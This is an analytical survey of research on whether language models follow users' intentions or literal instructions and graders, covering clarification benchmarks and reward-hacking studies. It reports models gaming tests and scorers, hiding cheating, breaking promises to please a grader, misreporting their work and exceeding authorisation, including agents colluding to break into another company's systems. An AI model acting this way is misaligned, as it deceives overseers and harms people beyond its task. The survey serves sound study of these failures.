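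1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100

that the model approves, and if approval is all it wants, it has no reason to avoid them. A judge as good as a person may be good enough to give advice without being good enough for this.

Other commenters doubted that GPT-4's judgement would be reliable in situations far from anything in its training, such as choosing the best possible future for humanity. Barnett thought this unfairly changed the standard, since hardly any human could make that choice either. A machine with ordinary common-sense morality wouldn't need to make it, because it would avoid drastic, irreversible actions and work out with people what to aim for.

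Barnett seems right on his narrow point. If the problem in Yudkowsky's essay on wishes was how much information builders have to supply, a model that can judge outcomes in English contains a lot of that information in a form the builders can use. But this supports only the part of the critics' argument that few people disputed.

MIRI kept its position in *The Problem* (2025), which observes that an AI can answer an ethics test as its developers want without having human values, and can behave obediently when that is convenient without being obedient. It treats choosing the right goal as less fundamental than getting any chosen goal into a machine. It argues that developers are so far from being able to "make wishes" with a superintelligence that they aren't on course for a "be careful what you wish for" disaster. MIRI therefore worries mainly about an AI that ends up pursuing something nobody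 chose, such as squiggles, rather than one that carries out an office-supply company's order to make paperclips.

Salib and Goldstein's point about imitation is the best answer to this. If a model learns to understand people by imitating them, it may pick up some of their motives in the same way. An ethics test can't settle whether it does, because a model could pass with or without those motives. Giving models real work with vague instructions and watching what they do is more informative.

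### Reading past the words

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model will do more than what it is literally told to do. In the main example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The payment records show that the timed-out payments had usually gone through, so a module that simply retries them will charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking her wouldn't help. The agent (a language model that can use tools and take actions) has to find it in the records.

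There are 64 such tasks in software and research, each with five requirements. The opening instruction covers at most two of them. When eight leading models received all five requirements in writing, they completed 61% to 83% of the tasks on the first attempt. With only the opening instruction, their success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 64% to 11%.

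The researchers also compared two sets of standing orders. One told the model to treat the instruction as complete and infer nothing beyond it, while the other told it to treat the instruction as evidence of what the task needed and to investigate. Under the second set, the eight models met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements on their first attempt. Developers can therefore make the same model more or less literal by changing a few sentences in its prompt, without changing what it knows about people. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that understands people will automatically read instructions as intended. It isn't evidence that models default to the literal reading, because these were told to follow it.

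The failures look more like a careless worker's mistakes than a paperclip maximiser's. Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts and attributed 72 to the agent's mishandling of evidence. In 25 cases, the agent made up a rule although the project documented a different one. In 21, the agent's own test showed the problem, and the agent did nothing about it. A superintelligence presumably wouldn't make such mistakes, so we can't infer much from the low scores about how it would read an instruction. But they do show that a system can be very good at carrying out a complete instruction and poor at filling the gaps in a partial one.

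### Noticing that something is missing

Some gaps can't be filled from the records because only the user knows the answer. The agent then has to notice the gap and ask instead of guessing.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 500 reports of real software faults as vague summaries. A second model played the user and used the full report to answer the agents' questions. When the prompt didn't mention questions, the agents almost never asked any, even if the summary left out most of what they needed. The researchers then gave each agent either the full report or the summary, with a prompt that mentioned asking. In the mild version, they told the agent it could ask if anything was unclear, and in the strong version, they told it that asking was critical to success.

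| Model | Asked about a vague summary: mild prompt | Strong prompt | Asked about a full report: mild prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 82% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 6% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 94% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An ideal agent would always ask questions when given the summary and never when given the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to this. Llama asked equally often in both cases, so whether it asked did not depend on whether information was missing. DeepSeek asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions more strongly.

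Qwen 3 Coder, which is about as good at fixing software as Claude Sonnet 4, could ask useful questions but never did so when asking was optional. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made questions compulsory, it asked about six per task and got more information from the user than any other model.

These models are old by now, but newer ones differ from one another just as much. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three of them office tasks with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its 100 sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through its work, and Sonnet 4.5 halfway through. A question asked that late may come after the model has already done something it can't undo.

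In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made the gaps harder to spot. They hid three to five in each of 300 software and database tasks, mostly where an agent would find them only after starting work. One task was to count "quick" pit stops in motor racing, with no definition of "quick". Claude Opus 4.6 completed 91% of the database tasks when it had all the information, but just under 40% when it had to decide what to ask. No model that had to decide what to ask completed much more than 10% of the software tasks.

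Those figures make the models look worse at asking than they are. An agent fails the whole task if it misses a single gap, and Opus 4.6 did ask about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of catching each of four gaps independently, it would catch all four only

0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14

or 14% of the time on any one attempt (the researchers allowed three). GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, asked about only 14% of the gaps. It completed 86% of the same tasks when it had the information, so it was nearly as capable as Opus 4.6 and far less inclined to ask.

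Knowing which question to ask can also be hard. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one fact missing and a list of possible questions. In the simplest kind, Janet eats one of her eggs and the model has to say how many are left, so it should ask how many she started with. The best models chose correctly more than 90% of the time in school maths, but no more than about half the time in logic puzzles and in planning how to stack blocks. Their choices were hardly any better on the logic puzzles they could solve once given the missing fact. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's may do much better. The result still counts against the assumption that a system able to solve a problem must also know what it needs to find out.

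### What the answers are worth

Asking helps a great deal when models do it. In the *Ambig-SWE* tests where models had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 89% as many faults from the vague summaries as from the full reports. DeepSeek and Llama reached only 59% and 54%.

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, deleted one or two pieces of information from tasks that models could otherwise do. With two pieces missing, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 completed at least once in three attempts fell from 100% to 39%, then rose to 81% when the model could ask a simulated user. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 40% and recovered to 77%. The recovery is more informative than the fall, which is partly due to the researchers picking half of these tasks because agents always failed them without the missing information. GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to, while the Gemini models asked too little.

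Pu and colleagues noticed that vague wording could mislead an agent more than a missing detail. An agent may realise that it doesn't know which file to use if the instruction leaves this out, but if the instruction mentions "the file", the agent often picks one confidently and carries on. "Maximise paperclips" is closer to the second case because it sounds complete.

The newest models have the same difficulty on larger jobs. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks based on real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna delivered working software in 6% of the jobs without asking questions, 49% after asking them, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash the figures were 5%, 39% and 71%. The best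 model, GPT-6 Astra, reached 67% after asking questions. Every agent was told to clarify the important details, so these results show how much asking helps, but not how often a model would ask unprompted.

After the questioning, the same study separately tested whether each agent could explain what the client wanted. For 6–8% of the requirements, the agent explained them correctly but delivered software that failed to meet them. This gap is small, and bad programming could account for all of it, but it shows that an agent's correct account of the client's wishes doesn't guarantee that its work will respect them.

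Asking questions only helps an agent with what it thinks to ask about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four kinds of agent software on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six vague or incomplete ones. Based on the questions the agents asked, the researchers estimate that answers could help them finish much of the work they had left incomplete, but would not fix most of the broken constraints. For the paperclip story, the reverse would be more reassuring. An agent that doesn't know how many paperclips to make may well ask, but its questions may not cover constraints such as not melting the shelving or not hurting anyone.

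### Training a model to ask

Models learn to read instructions well, first from human text and then from training on instructions. Asking seems to be a separate habit, since two models of similar skill can differ widely in how often they do it. There is some evidence that training can strengthen this habit. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model for asking about the hidden gaps without wasting questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between software and database work. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards for good questions asked more readily, succeeded more often and needed shorter conversations.

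Training can also weaken the habit of asking. Most tests of agents score only the finished work, so an agent that guesses correctly scores as well as one that asks. If each question also uses one of a limited number of steps, an agent trained on such a score has a reason to stop asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call for training that rewards more than finishing the task.

A reward for asking questions can penalise a model for asking about something its designers overlooked. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, a question counts as relevant only if it matches a gap that the designers deliberately left and recorded in advance. Any other question gets the reply "irrelevant question" and lowers the score. If the designers of a paperclip task had listed the size and colour of the clips as gaps but forgotten the shelving, a model that asked whether it could melt the shelving would lose marks.

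## Do language models act on the intention when their score rewards something else?

A model that does what its user meant usually also scores well, so its ordinary work can't show which of the two it was aiming for. To tell them apart, a test must let the model score higher by doing something the user didn't want. Raising the measured score in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking, and researchers have recorded a great deal of it since 2025.

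### Cheating and admitting it

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an early case. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a very fast program for a calculation. METR's scoring code worked out the correct answer, then timed o3's program and compared its output with that answer. The program found the stored answer and returned it instead of doing the calculation, and it also interfered with the timing.

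METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

This looks a lot like Bensinger's genie, which knows what people want and does something else. But a question asked afterwards shows only that o3 could recognise the mismatch, not that it had considered the matter while it was working. METR therefore also tried putting the intention into the instructions. It took a different task, added one of four messages to the prompt, and ran o3 20 times with each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey published by MIRI, reprints the results as percentages, which come to these numbers of runs:

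| Message added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to reward hack |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

Twenty runs is a small sample. If the true rate were 80% whatever the message, a result of 19 or more would still turn up about 7% of the time, and 14 or fewer about 20% of the time. So we can't tell whether any of the messages helped, or whether asking for the intended method backfired. What we can say is that none of them came close to stopping the behaviour, even though o3 now had the designer's wishes in front of it before it started. (METR concedes that the Alzheimer's story probably looked contrived to the model.)

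METR found that o3 reward hacked in only 0.7% of its runs on a set of tasks called HCAST. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. In RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to get around and may have given o3 the idea. Many of the HCAST tasks may have offered no easy way to cheat, so the low rate there isn't proof of restraint.

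METR had also paid people to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and it knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But the people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR occasionally caught them doing that.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

It can be hard to tell whether an odd solution is a cheat or a clever idea. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks that come with a written description and a set of tests, and alters the tests to contradict the description. In one task, the right answer to a counting problem is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program that follows the description must fail the altered tests, so any program that passes them violates the description.

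The researchers told the models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, rather than shape their code around it. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the impossible tests in a group of tasks taken from real software projects, but only 2.9% in a comparable group of short programming puzzles.

On the puzzles, cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the tests were self-contradictory, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so it seems harsh to call the result disobedience. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time under a slightly stricter version that left out the request to pass the tests.

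Strict wording helped much less on the larger software tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Zhong and colleagues got better results by letting models hand faulty tasks over to a human, which cut GPT-5's rate to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

When GPT-5 had an honest way to hand the task back, it often took it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was determined to pass the tests by any means. A paperclip maximiser wouldn't hand its order back just because its managers had given it a form for doing so, since that would make no clips. Perhaps GPT-5 had learned that it must always deliver something, and a false pass was the closest thing it could deliver when it had no way to hand the task back.

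### Telling a model that the shortcut is acceptable

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to reward hack in training. According to Rogero, the model became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt the systems monitoring it and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

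Anthropic had more success with inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still reward hack, but it is then following instructions. Rogero cautions that nobody understands very well why this helps, that other researchers have found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends using it alongside other protections.

What a model learns from a shortcut seems to depend on what people have told it they want, even though the shortcut earns the same reward with or without permission. This result counts against the view that reward alone determines the goal a network learns. In the same way, an office worker who secretly takes pens home may get used to stealing, while one who has the boss's permission learns that the pens are free. If something similar happens in training, a model's grasp of human intentions can make reward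 hacking more harmful, because a system with no idea what its makers wanted couldn't learn to defy them.

This also gives the critics some support, because it suggests that intentions shape a model's conduct, at least when developers state them honestly during training. But developers can permit the shortcut only if they know or at least suspect that it exists.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

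By the summer of 2026, reward hacking was interfering with measurements of models' capabilities. METR rates a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR (2026) couldn't settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended too much on how METR treated the model's cheating.

METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts at nearly seven working weeks. Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide because every attempt at several of the long tasks had involved cheating, which left no data for those tasks.

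METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It detected a higher rate of cheating for Sol than for any other public model it had tested with the same software, but says the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect the rate. Some of the attempts exploited bugs, and others used strategies that the task had ruled out. METR didn't report asking Sol whether it knew what the designers wanted, so we learn less from this case than from o3's about whether a model acts on what it knows its designers want. But METR also noted that Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, which suggests it had some idea that someone would object.

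METR found it partly reassuring that most of this cheating was done openly. If OpenAI's monitoring picks up ordinary cheating, it would probably also pick up something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR would be more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. That worry is reasonable, but it raises Danaher's objection to Bostrom's argument, that good behaviour stops counting as evidence of anything.

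### The agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test whose instructions clearly told each one to break into a target program using only one specified weakness, but the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way.

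About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found one another and began to share ideas, many of them about cheating. Some 700 of these agents joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They could already produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had ignored the rule about the specified weakness.

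The agents attacked another company to satisfy a scorer they had only assumed existed. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI wasn't using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have got perfect marks by handing in what they had.

This is strong evidence against the claim that a system that understands its instructions will follow them. The agents discussed the rule at length. Those that joined the attack realised it was out of scope and unethical, and used their understanding of the rule to work out how to look as if they had obeyed it.

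It is less clear that each agent wanted only a high score. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to do. A few of these agents had less to lose, since they thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Agents also gave helping their peers as a reason for taking part. OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

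The investigation has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was one of the models involved, and they warn that its summaries may be too favourable to the agents. They had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined the group, and we don't know how many of those would have refused and how many never had the chance.

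### A model held back

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

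Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* gives one possible reason. The new model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls laziness, or stopping before the work is finished. Jain finds it difficult to get a model to push through obstacles and still stay within its permissions. The office-supply company would face the same difficulty. It wants a machine that doesn't give up on an order as soon as the wire runs out, but training the machine more firmly to finish orders may make it more likely to melt down the shelving for metal.

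None of this establishes that Astra was trying to maximise a score, and the press accounts don't report how often the behaviour occurred. Still, the decision supports the earlier point that companies have commercial reasons to want machines that do what customers mean. OpenAI tested for the problem, found it, and cancelled the launch because of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will look for the root cause and then use training that rewards the correct behaviour. This could work if the people or programs giving the rewards can tell correct behaviour from a good imitation of it.

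### Did the models misunderstand?

Some apparent cheating is probably confusion. In one of the impossible tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using outdated settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer one of them. The model complied with the test and said it was keeping the program compatible with older versions. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or an honest mistake. METR had similar trouble with a task that banned certain operations, because models that used them anyway might have forgotten the ban.

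A model could also understand the instructions and believe that the user wants a high score. People who supply tests usually do want the code to pass them. METR suggests that models might see its tasks as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. On some tasks, o3 reliably judged that its hacks were what the user intended. Rogero quotes a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often see an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

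The critics should hope for this explanation, because if the model is trying to follow the intended reading and has got it wrong, a more intelligent model should do better. The evidence so far is mixed. Rogero cites a study by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for the GPT models. Stronger models also usually cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*, but the newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. On a third benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models cheated less. Greater ability also brings more ways to cheat, so a falling rate would be stronger evidence about a model's aims than a rising one.

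Misunderstanding can't account for every case, because it doesn't fit o3's ten answers of "no" or the agents that called their own attack unethical and carried on.

### Is it only a habit?

METR's tests don't reward the model, since its score goes into a report and never changes its weights. METR therefore treats reward hacking on these tests as evidence of what the model learned earlier, in training that probably resembled them. The hacking may be a habit left over from that training rather than an attempt to get a high score.

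Rogero retells a harmless example from OpenAI. To give its models more personality, the company had built a scoring system that favoured a "nerdy" style, and the system happened to give higher marks to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those marks started mentioning goblins. OpenAI then used their answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT ended up mentioning goblins far too often. The habit stuck because training had rewarded it, much as the shape detector would go on accepting miniature paperclips. ChatGPT need not have worked out that its graders liked goblins.

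If reward hacking is a habit of this kind, it should stay much the same after a change in the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to test this. The study used versions of o3 saved at different points during its training, before OpenAI had given it any safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them on large numbers of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding job in which it had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The copies broke it at these rates:

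| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leaders want honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

This experiment is useful because it sets the grader against the leaders. In earlier trials, Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preferences, and models tended to assume that everyone else agreed, so a model that followed the grader might have been trying to please its user. Here the model had learned that the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader wanted, so it couldn't be serving them by siding with the grader. A fixed habit of breaking promises wouldn't produce the gap either, because the two late copies had identical training until they read different documents.

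In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its answers are usually graded on whether the tests pass, called its own plan "explicit deception", and went ahead with it.

The effect also appeared in tasks that didn't involve promises. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, Højmark and colleagues taught the models that the grader, users and leaders preferred different styles, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly chose the grader's preferred style over those of users and leaders, though the change was small or uncertain on some tasks. Their choice between users' and leaders' styles hardly changed. In another model, training that rewarded cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

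One reason for caution is that the o3 versions are not the model that OpenAI released. Another is that the promise-breaking test resembled the scenarios in the invented documents. In one trial run, the method also found that a model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks, even though it had been trained to please users above all. The researchers blame weak training of that model. Even if the method is biased towards the grader, a constant bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew from 16 points to 78 between the early and late versions.

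### Consulting the wrong people

These results don't fit the paperclip maximiser very well. A machine with a fixed literal goal would have behaved the same way whichever documents it had read. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, and broke it 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted results. In both cases it was working out what somebody wanted and acting on it, as the critics expect an intelligent machine to do. But it followed the grader's wishes even when the people who ran the company wanted the opposite. Kruel's believer studies God's law because he is devoted to God, and o3 seems to have had a similar devotion to the grader.

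Whether a model follows its developers' intention or its grader may not matter much while the grader rewards what the developers want. In ordinary use, language models mostly do the job they are given. Rogero cites a study of real coding sessions, by the research group Transluce, which found that models often exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work, but classed just under 2% of the sessions as severe. A model that tries to satisfy its grader could have produced many of the good sessions as well as the bad ones.

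It is getting harder to distinguish models that act on the intention from models that pursue the score, because models sometimes notice that they are being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated in a prompt that the user and the grader wanted different things, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and did what the user wanted. Another model also did what the user wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

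Højmark and colleagues expect that when a model believes nobody is grading it, its behaviour will depend on whether it cares what its users meant or only about the grader's approval. A model that cares what its users meant would still have their intentions to guide it. The researchers don't claim to know what a model that cares only about approval would do, since it would have nothing to guide it.
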